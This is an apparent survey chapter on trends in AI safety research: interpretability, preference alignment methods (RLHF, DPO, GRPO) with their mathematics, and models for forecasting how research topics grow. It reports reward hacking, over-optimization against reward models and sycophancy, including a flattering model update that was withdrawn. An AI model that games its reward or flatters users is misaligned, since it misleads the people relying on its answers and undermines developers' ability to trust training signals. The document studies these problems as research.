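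On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts began by detecting one concept and expanded from there. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether short descriptions can predict when a neuron will fire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that researchers can ignore most activations. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

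These results justify continuing the ambitious programme, but they do not yet show that it will succeed. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as "one job" and how many weak activations are included. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures. Labelling each neuron would also not explain how neurons combine to produce a decision. The practical programme has a better record on present safety problems, but it may miss problems its monitors were not built to find.

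The change will take time to reach the publication record, if it does at all. The 2025 review that listed 44 papers on sparse coding listed only three under pragmatic interpretability. Work begun after Anthropic's announcement is very unlikely to appear in conference proceedings before the second half of 2027. Anthropic also published both the announcement and the paper on natural-language autoencoders on its own research site, which conference counts do not cover.

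## Preference alignment since 2022

Researchers in preference alignment use people's judgements to change what a model has learned. Their work on language models grew out of a much smaller literature, mostly about robots.

### Reward learning before language models

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for the results, and learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Someone first has to write the rule that sets the reward, which is easy for a game with a score but very hard for a task like being a good assistant. In reward learning, the system learns the rule from people instead.

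*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) identified three CSET citation clusters that contained a lot of this work.

| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share on reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that learn from people and work with them, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% |
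| People who teach robots or give them feedback | 435 | 62% |

The estimates have a margin of about ten percentage points and imply roughly 2,900 papers on reward learning. The three clusters together had 4,039 papers, compared with 6,154 in the robustness clusters. Their output grew more steadily, without a boom like the one in adversarial examples. The most cited works were a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations and two papers, from 2000 and 2004, on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from someone's behaviour what reward that person might be pursuing.

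Toner and Acharya thought reward learning fitted the label "AI safety" awkwardly. It can help give a system a goal that matches its operator's intentions, but many of the papers were about making robots more responsive to individual users. The same two motives, safety and a better product, later drove the work on language models.

Language researchers had meanwhile been using reinforcement learning without human comparisons. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how these researchers rewarded models for high scores on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. The models learned to earn high scores with text that was not fluent. This is an early example of reward hacking, where a system raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

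RLHF began in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between pairs of short video clips to train systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) dates the first use on language models to 2019. The 2019 work already used a learned reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Over the next three years, researchers applied the method to summarization, question answering with a web browser, and dialogue.

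### InstructGPT and the RLHF objective

In early 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that followed instructions. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on answers written by people. It then had contractors rank several answers to the same prompt and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

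The reward model depends on an assumption about how people choose, called the Bradley–Terry model. Write x for a prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two answers, and r(x, y) for the reward of an answer. In the notation of Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the probability that a person prefers y₁ is:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If both answers have the same reward, each wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would leave these probabilities unchanged. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all the comparisons, where y_w is the answer that won and y_l is the one that lost.

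In the last stage, the developers adjust the language model π, which gives each answer a probability π(y|x), to solve this problem:

maximise over π the average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The average is over prompts and the model's own answers to them. π_ref is the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Without this penalty, the model could move towards answers unlike any that people had compared, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

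The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each, and 73% of people prefer A, so that A's reward is higher by 1. The trained model then gives A 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1, even though 27% of people prefer B.

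InstructGPT made a strong commercial case for RLHF. OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in much the same way, on conversations. RLHF then became the standard approach, and Raheja and Pochhi list GPT-4 and Claude among the models aligned with it.

### Direct preference optimization

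The usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is unstable and needs several large networks in memory at once. In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

DPO starts from the exact solution above. Solving it for the reward gives:

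r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the comparisons:

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

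In words, training makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one, with both measured against the starting model.

The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can improve even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss has improved, but the model now gives the preferred answer half as often, and the lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be worse than either. Raheja and Pochhi trace this failure, known as likelihood displacement, to the fixed dataset. In RLHF, the model writes new answers during training and receives scores for them, so it can find good answers that are not in the dataset. DPO learns only from the answers it is given, and it tends to do worse than PPO when the comparisons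 lack variety.

Many variants followed. Identity preference optimization (IPO) changes the loss to reduce overfitting, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single "good" or "bad" labels instead of pairs, and SimPO drops the starting model from the formula. Each needs only a different loss function and a dataset of judgements, which a university group has the resources to test. This probably helped the number of papers grow, though no one has measured the effect.

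### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

For some tasks, a program can check answers, so people don't need to judge which is better. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model receives a reward of 1 if its answer passes the check and 0 if it fails.

Developers often combine RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in early 2024. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect for each prompt. GRPO does without it by having the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing their rewards R₁, R₂ and so on:

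A_i = ( R_i − average of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an A_i of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

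| Method | Where the training signal comes from | Separate reward model | Model writes new answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Human comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Human comparisons | No | No |
| RLVR, often with GRPO | A program that checks the answer | No | Yes |

RLVR replaces the human comparisons with automatic checks, while GRPO only changes how the model learns from a reward. Developers can therefore also use GRPO with a reward model fitted to human preferences. DeepSeek used both kinds of reward to train R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO famous in January 2025. It used automatic checks for mathematics and code, and preference-based reward models to make general answers helpful and harmless.

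### The publication curve

Most available counts of preference-alignment papers show very fast growth, though they differ too much in venue and definition to form a single curve. According to the arXiv counts in *A genealogy of AI safety*, the number of RLHF papers nearly tripled each year on average between 2021 and 2025. Gehrmann found exponential growth in Google Scholar results for the phrase "reward model" up to 2025. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) separated the long-term trend in arXiv papers on language models from the yearly conference cycle and found a notable surge in only a few research directions, including RLHF.

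At least 295 of the 457 papers on "alignment training" in the 2026 conference classification, or nearly two-thirds, appeared between 2024 and mid-2026. The classification includes 215 safety papers from before 2024. Of these, 105 are from 2020 to 2022, when adversarial robustness was the largest topic, so at most 52 of those 105 could have been about alignment training. The minimum of 295 assumes that all the other 110 were, so the true proportion is probably higher.

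PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* used a keyword count and found 503 papers on alignment, RLHF or preference optimization at that one conference, more than the classification's total for eight years. These were 22% of the conference's papers on language models and 9.3% of all its posters. Much work on preference optimization has no stated connection to the safety of advanced systems, so the classification presumably counts it as general capabilities research.

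The keyword count, by contrast, is probably too high because it includes papers that have little to do with preferences. Paper Notes' *Alignment & RLHF* summarises 42 papers from ICLR 2026 under that heading. Judging by the summaries, 21 train on preferences or build reward models, 15 are about jailbreaks, defences, unlearning and similar subjects, five refine GRPO or related algorithms, and one is about model architecture. If the 503 papers were a similar mixture, about 250, or nearly 5% of the conference, would be on preference alignment. This is a rough guess from a small selection.

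There is also no matching count for 2025, so the 2026 figure does not show whether the topic's share is rising or falling. ICLR (2026) accepted 45% more papers than the year before, so the number of accepted preference-alignment papers had to grow 45% for the topic to keep its share.

Counts of reinforcement-learning papers are a poor substitute for counts of preference-alignment papers. Khanbayov and Kurban found 138 papers on reinforcement learning at five conferences in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025, but its share of all papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. They suggest that work on RLHF and reasoning sped up the growth in 2024 and 2025. The totals combine RLHF with robotics and games, and can miss papers on DPO, which uses no reinforcement learning. A large shift in what reinforcement-learning researchers work on could therefore barely change the totals.

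### The shift from RLHF to GRPO

Such a change did happen within reinforcement learning. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label papers that users of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had selected as notable. In mid-2024, about 25% of the reinforcement-learning papers had RLHF as a keyword. By early 2025, GRPO appeared in about 65%, and RLVR was also rising. Among papers on large language models in general, RLHF and DPO declined while GRPO, RLVR and step-by-step reasoning gained.

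Du and colleagues describe this as a clear shift from preference-based training to verifiable rewards. The direction is convincing and fits the release of DeepSeek-R1, but the size of the change is less certain.

The sample covers only 2–3% of arXiv, and it consists of papers that attracted attention at the time. Such papers probably follow the news more closely than the rest of the literature. The monthly numbers are also small. The dataset has 1,268 papers on reinforcement learning over 35 months, an average of 36 a month. 25% of that would be nine papers, and the real number for mid-2024 was probably lower, because reinforcement learning surged only in 2025.

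The keywords can also apply to the same paper, since RLHF describes where the reward comes from and GRPO describes how the model learns from it. A paper that uses GRPO with a reward model trained on human preferences could get only the GRPO label, although it is still about preference alignment. Raheja and Pochhi include GRPO in their table of preference-learning methods. Some of the apparent move away from preferences may therefore reflect researchers switching from PPO to other algorithms.

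Even a real fall in share does not always mean fewer papers, as the research on bias in language models showed. Suppose 40 papers on reinforcement learning appear in one month, and 25% of them are on RLHF. If 200 appear in the same month a year later, and 8% are on RLHF, its share has fallen by two-thirds but the number of RLHF papers has risen from 10 to 16. Du and colleagues observed the same effect for the broader topic of large language models, which lost share while the number of papers on them kept growing.

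The arXiv count of 1,777 RLHF papers in 2025 makes a collapse that year very unlikely. RLHF is probably no longer the fashionable topic, though, since new researchers in reinforcement learning are more likely to start with reasoning. Author-chosen keywords for ICLR 2026 are consistent with this. In Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, "reinforcement learning" appears 1,200 times once its two capitalisations are combined, while neither RLHF nor DPO is among the eight most common keywords.

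### Where training still needs preferences

A program can check a proof or a piece of code, but it cannot check whether a condolence letter is kind or whether a summary omits what the reader most needs. For such open-ended tasks, developers still need some account of what people want.

One newer approach uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. For a medical question, the rubric might require the answer to mention certain warning signs and say when to see a doctor. Another model checks the answer against each criterion, so the reward looks a lot like a verifiable one. But someone still has to choose and weight the criteria, so human preferences enter training through the rubric instead of through comparisons. *Chasing the Tail*, an ICLR 2026 paper in the Paper Notes selection, argues that reward models fail mainly because they misjudge the very best answers. It builds rubrics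 by asking what separates a good answer from a better one.

Researchers are also still improving ordinary reward models, with less human labour per comparison. Skywork-Reward-V2 combined human checking with automatic labelling to collect about a million preference pairs, then used reward models to expand the set to 26 million. The resulting reward models beat earlier open models on seven benchmarks. Most of the preferences in the data are therefore machine predictions of what humans would prefer.

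Gehrmann argues that research on reward models repeats earlier work on evaluation metrics, which also score the quality of text. Fewer than 10% of the citations in either literature go to the other. To test whether this matters, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better one 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, while GPT-4o scored 71% and 77%. CometKiwi therefore beat GPT-4o only in some cases, but the benchmark's creators had not tried it before concluding that hard translations needed more sophisticated methods.

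The hardest remaining problem is that people want different things, while the standard method fits one reward to everyone. Suppose 60% of the comparisons favour answer A over answer B. This could mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 60% of people always want A and the other 40% always want B. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases, but always giving A would suit everyone in the first case and fail 40% of people in the second. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal such groups, and that people would have to rank at least three answers.

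Several of the ICLR 2026 papers address this problem. One paper's method learns a separate preference profile for each user, and another's tries to give each group influence in proportion to its size. Researchers in other disciplines are also working on the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites papers from 2026 on learning from varied human feedback in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and on choosing which comparisons to collect in *Operations Research*. As with explainability, a researcher who looked only at machine-learning conferences would miss this part of the wave.

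Better statistics cannot settle whose preferences should count. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that annotators' judgements shape the values a model learns, but that managers and clients often decide which values annotators should apply. A reward model therefore reflects the company's policies, such as which requests to refuse, as well as the annotators' own tastes.

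### Benefits and limits for safety

Preference training made models better behaved. In OpenAI's tests, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text (21% against 41%). It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Developers later added comparisons that favoured refusing dangerous requests. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model made those comparisons using a written list of principles, so people no longer had to label harmful answers.

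The best-studied limit is over-optimization, where a model trained too hard against a reward model gets worse by the standard the reward model was supposed to represent. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "true" standard and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they trained language models against a small one, its score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed a simple formula:

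true score = d × ( a − b log d )

It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it. In the experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not raise the peak.

Sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, can arise even when the reward model predicts people's choices correctly, whereas over-optimization exploits the reward model's errors. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that five leading assistants were sycophantic across several kinds of task. When they analysed a dataset of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Because people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored it higher, more data of the same kind would not fix the problem.

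In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings favored flattering answers because users liked them. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

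Preference training also makes answers less varied. Robert Kirk and colleagues showed in 2023 that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar prompts better than ordinary training on examples did, but substantially reduced the diversity of their answers. One reason is that a small β turns a 73% majority into near-unanimity, as in the earlier calculation with answers A and B. With no penalty, the model gives only the highest-scoring answer, which Raheja and Pochhi describe as preference collapse. This most disadvantages people whose preferences were already rare in the data.

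Critics within AI safety make the broader objection that RLHF research may have increased overall risk, even though it made each model better behaved. They argue that RLHF turned language models into products people would pay for, and that the success of ChatGPT set off a race between companies to build more powerful systems. Christiano replied in 2023 that the effect on the pace of AI was probably small, because companies would have found other ways to make their models useful. He also argued that researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study its failures and move on to harder problems, such as supervising a model that knows more than its judges. Neither side can show what would have happened without RLHF, but Christiano's second argument has held up well, because the experiments on over-optimization and sycophancy needed working reward models.

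Preference training, with comparisons from people or from other models, is also still the main alignment method in products. Verifiable rewards teach a model to solve problems but not how to respond to a user in distress or when to refuse a request, and filters can only block bad answers. This is a strong argument for continuing preference research on tasks where people can recognise a good answer, but a much weaker one for long proofs, large programs or plans that a judge cannot check. On those tasks, preference training rewards whatever looks best to the judge, so a wrong answer that looks right can receive as much reward as a correct one.

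## How well earlier curves predict the next one

Explainability gained share at the main conferences until 2023, then lost nearly half of it in two years while the number of papers barely changed. To predict whether preference alignment will do the same, a forecaster has to estimate when and at what level its growth will slow. Researchers have modelled the growth of scientific topics since the 1960s. Their models describe finished waves well but are much less reliable for waves that are still growing.

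### Logistic growth and exhausted topics

Derek Price, a founder of the quantitative study of science, divided the growth of knowledge into a slow start, a phase of exponential growth and a phase of saturation, which lasts until a new idea restarts growth. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, review the models that followed. The simplest is the logistic curve, which has the shape of an S:

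N(t) = K / ( 1 + [ (K − N₀) / N₀ ] × e^(−rt) )

N(t) is the number of papers in year t, N₀ the number in year 0, r the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while N is far below K. The yearly increase is largest when N reaches half of K and shrinks after that.

Some analysts fit an S-curve to the number of papers published each year, which implies that yearly output will level off. Others fit it to the running total, which implies that yearly output will rise to a peak and then fall back towards zero.

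A model by Daley gives one reason why output might fall. It treats a topic as a list of M sub-problems, each worth one paper. Next year's output is proportional to this year's output and to the number of sub-problems left:

x_(t+1) = b × x_t × (M − all papers so far)

With M = 1,000, b = 0.0022 and 20 papers in year 0, output climbs to 249 papers in year 4 and drops to 21 in year 7, because by then researchers have solved almost every sub-problem on the list. The model fits a narrow technical question better than it fits the waves in machine learning, where the list kept growing. Work on small image perturbations might have run out of sub-problems, but language models gave robustness researchers new ones.

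### Why early counts do not fix the ceiling

Two topics with very different ceilings on yearly output can look the same for years. Each topic below starts with 20 papers a year, and its yearly output follows a logistic curve.

| Year | Ceiling 1,000, r = 0.8 | Ceiling 4,000, r = 0.8 | Ceiling 4,000, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 43 | 44 | 42 |
| 2 | 92 | 97 | 88 |
| 3 | 184 | 210 | 182 |
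| 6 | 713 | 1,516 | 1,246 |
| 8 | 925 | 3,006 | 2,679 |

In year 3, the first two topics differ by only 26 papers, although one ceiling is four times the other. By year 6, the second topic has more than twice as many papers as the first. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate r, which makes the problem worse. The third topic, with a slightly lower growth rate, is only two papers behind the first in year 3. Chance alone could easily move a count of 184 by 14 papers, and a small change in vocabulary could move a keyword count by more.

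The slowdown becomes easy to see only when a topic reaches about half its ceiling. The first topic reaches that point just before year 5 and the second about 20 months later. By then the forecaster knows much more about the ceiling, but half of the growth has already happened.

The same difficulty arises with real epidemics. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) concludes that nobody can forecast the turning point of a spreading epidemic with certainty. Forecasts are reliable in the short term, but after that the possible paths diverge extremely fast.

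### Epidemic models of ideas

Epidemic models try to improve on the logistic curve by describing how researchers enter and leave a topic. They divide researchers into four groups. Susceptible researchers (S) might take up the topic, exposed ones (E) are learning it, active ones (I, for "infected") publish on it, and recovered ones (R) have stopped. With N as the total, the groups change as follows:

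dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Λ is the rate at which new people join the pool, and β measures how effectively active researchers pass the topic on. An apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years on average, unless further contact with active researchers (measured by ρ) shortens it. A researcher then stays active for 1/γ years. β/γ is the reproductive number, the average number of people one active researcher draws in when nearly everyone is still susceptible.

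ChatGPT enlarged the pool of people who might work on preference alignment, and DPO probably shortened the time they needed to learn how. Both changes speed up growth, but neither shows up in earlier paper counts.

Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, tested several such models on Feynman diagrams, a method of calculating how particles interact. They knew from letters, interviews and lecture notes how the diagrams had spread among physicists in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after 1949. The best-fitting model also included sceptics, who competed with the adopters for recruits. The first six years of data were compatible with either side eventually winning, so to get estimates, the team allowed only solutions in which the adopters won, as they had in reality.

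The "recovered" group was also a poor fit for ideas. People can become immune to a disease, but a physicist who stopped using Feynman diagrams could start again whenever they were useful. Researchers who have moved from reward models to verifiable rewards can also go back.

*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) fitted the four equations to the growing number of authors in six fields. The fits were very good, and the estimates were somewhat plausible. For prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, β was 0.69 and γ was 0.37, so the average researcher stayed active for 2.7 years and drew in about 1.9 others. Apprenticeships lasted between 1.4 and 5 years in all six fields.

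The model has nine adjustable numbers (five rates and the starting sizes of the four groups), so a good fit is weak evidence. It fitted both research on cosmic strings, which followed an S-curve, and research on cosmological inflation, which grew in almost a straight line for over 20 years. For quantum computing, the team had the pool of recruits start growing only in 1990, to match a take-off they already knew about.

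The model also predicted that research on carbon nanotubes would begin to saturate within about a decade, and that research on quantum computing would show some saturation within five to ten years. In the late 2010s, governments and companies began to spend heavily on building quantum computers. Even if growth had slowed by then, a curve fitted in 2008 could not have accounted for the researchers this money attracted.

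Later work moved from counting authors to tracing their connections. In *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (2009), Kiss, Broom and colleagues followed research on the protein kinesin through 171 disciplines from 1985 to 2007. They fitted an epidemic model first to the number of disciplines involved, then to which disciplines they were. The first fit gave an average learning period of 15.5 years and the second gave 4 years, from the same data. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (2009), Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur mapped who wrote papers with whom in eight fields, from inception to maturity. Such maps may show that a field has matured, but they do not give a ceiling for its growth.

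The best evidence for a common shape comes from *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021). It fitted a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, to 72 fields in subjects such as physics, mathematics and computer science. After it rescaled time separately for each field, the 72 histories lined up on a single curve. A Gumbel curve takes about one and a half times as long to fall from its peak to half that height as it takes to rise from half to the peak. But the rescaling uses each field's peak date and curve width, and a forecaster would need to predict both for preference alignment.

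### Abrupt surges and an early-warning signature

Khanbayov and Kurban distinguish AI topics that surge from those that grow smoothly. In the 80,814 papers they studied from five conferences, a surging topic stays marginal for years and then spreads across venues within one to three years. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are one of the clearest cases.

| Year | All papers, five conferences | Papers on diffusion models | Share |
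|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | 128 | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 757 | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 1,696 | 11.8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 2,101 | 10.6% |

Reinforcement learning, their example of smooth growth, kept roughly the same share of papers from 2017 to 2025. Diffusion models gained share quickly, but by 2025, three years after their surge began, their share had started to fall, although the number of papers was still rising. A machine-learning topic can therefore reach its highest share much sooner than explainability did.

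Khanbayov and Kurban then looked for signs that a topic is about to surge. Their early-warning signature has four criteria, and a topic must meet all of them:

- Recency: the topic first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Acceleration: its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- Spread: it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- Scale: it had between 5 and 300 papers that year.

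They set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022. They then checked which topics at least tripled their 2022 paper count in at least one year from 2023 to 2025.

| | At least tripled | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 tripled, a precision of 27%. Picking topics at random would have given 13.5%, the proportion of all 223 topics that tripled. The signature flagged 19 of the 30 topics that tripled, a recall of 63%. A flagged topic was nearly four times as likely to triple as an unflagged one (27% against 7%), which is useful for choosing what to watch, even though almost three out of four warnings were false.

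The test was also not completely blind. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds from early data, but they chose the kinds of criteria after examining five known surges, so the criteria partly reflect the period being tested. Those surges included language models and 3D Gaussian splatting, a scene-rendering method that first appeared at these conferences in 2024.

A topic's paper count triples more easily when the conferences are growing. The five conferences together grew 2.27-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic could triple its count by 2025 by raising its share of papers by only about a third. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on many separate devices, is classed as a false alarm because its count peaked at only 2.5 times its 2022 level. Khanbayov and Kurban describe it as having plateaued, but even in 2025 a count that high would have been a slightly larger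 share of papers than in 2022.

The signature missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, because the keyword was too old to pass the recency test. It is designed to find new topics and misses revivals. In the 2025 data it flags mechanistic interpretability as a separate keyword, with 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban expect that topic to reach perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. This will be a good test, because at the signature's past precision a flagged topic would have only about a one-in-four chance of tripling.

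The signature is of little use for predicting the future of preference alignment, which has already surged. ICLR alone probably accepted about 250 papers on it in 2026, so the total for five conferences would almost certainly exceed the limit of 300. The signature also gives no estimate of how high a surge will go or how long it will last.

### Hype-cycle phases and the one-month half-life

Du and colleagues also tried to classify later stages. They used Gartner's hype cycle, a chart in which a technology passes from excitement through disappointment to steady use. For each month, they measured a topic's share of all topic labels given to that month's notable papers. For each topic with at least 15 papers, they then compared its average share over the last three months with its highest monthly share, and measured its trend over the last six months.

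| Phase | Rule |
|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | Active for at most 8 months, or fewer than 200 papers with over 60% of them from the last 8 months |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Above 70% of the highest share, which came in the last 6 months; or above 65% and rising by more than 0.1 percentage points a month |
| Trough of disillusionment | Below 65% of the highest share and rising by at most 0.03 points a month; or below 75% and falling by more than 0.1 points a month |
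| Slope of enlightenment | Below 65% of the highest share but rising by more than 0.03 points a month |
| Plateau of productivity | Everything else |

These rules place reinforcement learning at the peak, and large language models and diffusion models in the trough, although the number of papers on both was still increasing. "Disillusionment" is a misleading name for a topic that is growing more slowly than its neighbours. The rules place mechanistic interpretability on the plateau, while Khanbayov and Kurban place it just before a surge. One study measures a share of popular preprints and the other counts conference papers, so both results may be correct, but a forecaster could use them to support opposite predictions.

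Du and colleagues also report that the median topic took 8 months to reach its highest share and 1 month to fall to half that share. If topics really faded that fast, preference alignment could fade between two conferences. The Gumbel curve has the opposite shape, falling more slowly than it rises.

Random variation in small counts can produce a one-month half-life without any decline in interest. Suppose papers on a topic arrive at random around a fixed average for 35 months, the length of the study. One month will have the most papers by luck, and the next will usually be closer to the average. The table gives the approximate probability that the month after the highest one has at most half as many papers.

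| Average papers a month | Papers in 35 months | Typical highest month | Chance of falling to half or less the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 3 or 4 | 85% |
| 3 | 105 | 7 | 70% |
| 5 | 175 | 10 | 60% |
| 10 | 350 | 17 | 40% |

For constant topics with up to about 175 papers, the median half-life would therefore be one month. Many of the topics Du and colleagues measured were probably smaller than that, since the minimum was 15 papers and the dataset's 13,388 papers have 6,673 different topic labels. The real data should be even noisier in the early months, when the platform received as few as 259 papers a month, compared with 923 at its busiest.

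The same noise affects which phase a topic is assigned to. A topic with a constant underlying rate of one paper a month has no upward trend, and its current average is far below the month when it had the most papers by chance, so the rules would usually place it in the trough.

The 8-month rise is harder to attribute to chance. In a constant topic, the highest month could come at any time, so the median time to the peak would be about half the period covered, or 17 months for a topic present throughout. Newer topics have shorter records, which would lower the median, but real growth probably contributes too. An analyst could measure real decline by using quarterly shares and only topics with several hundred papers. Until then, the one-month half-life is no reason to expect preference alignment to collapse.

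### The four waves by age

The remaining approach compares preference alignment directly with the three earlier waves at the same age. In *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, Bettencourt and Kaiser warn that scientific fields are hard to define and compare, even though they seem to pass through similar stages. The waves in the table below are hard to compare because no source counts all four in the same way. The table dates adversarial robustness from 2013, when the first attacks on deep image classifiers appeared, and fairness and explainability from 2016, when the COMPAS dispute and LIME drew in many researchers.

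| Wave | Count by years since onset | Share by years since onset |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness, from 2013 | Over 1,000 papers in total by year 6; about 2,900 a year by year 13 (arXiv lists) | 4.7% of NeurIPS in year 7; probably lower since |
| Fairness, from 2016 | 98 in year 4; 212 in year 7; 462 in year 9 (six conferences) | Highest in year 8, about 70% above year 4; down 18% in year 9 |
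| Explainability, from 2016 | 134 in year 4; 393 in year 7; 405 in year 9 (six conferences) | Highest in year 7, about 60% above year 4; 11% below year 4 by year 9 |
| Preference alignment, from 2017 | 25 in year 4; 1,777 in year 8 (RLHF on arXiv) | Nearly 5% of ICLR in year 9 (rough estimate) |
| Preference alignment, from 2022 | 25 in the year before onset; 1,777 in year 3 (RLHF on arXiv) | Nearly 5% of ICLR in year 4 (rough estimate) |

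The fairness and explainability shares use the same imperfect ratio as before. arXiv includes far more papers than six conferences accept, so only the timing within each row can be compared, not the size of counts in different rows.

None of the three earlier waves shows a lasting fall in publication count. Explainability comes closest to a plateau, starting in year 7. Its share also peaked that year, and the share for fairness peaked in year 8. Adversarial robustness had lost share by year 12, but the sources do not show when its share peaked.

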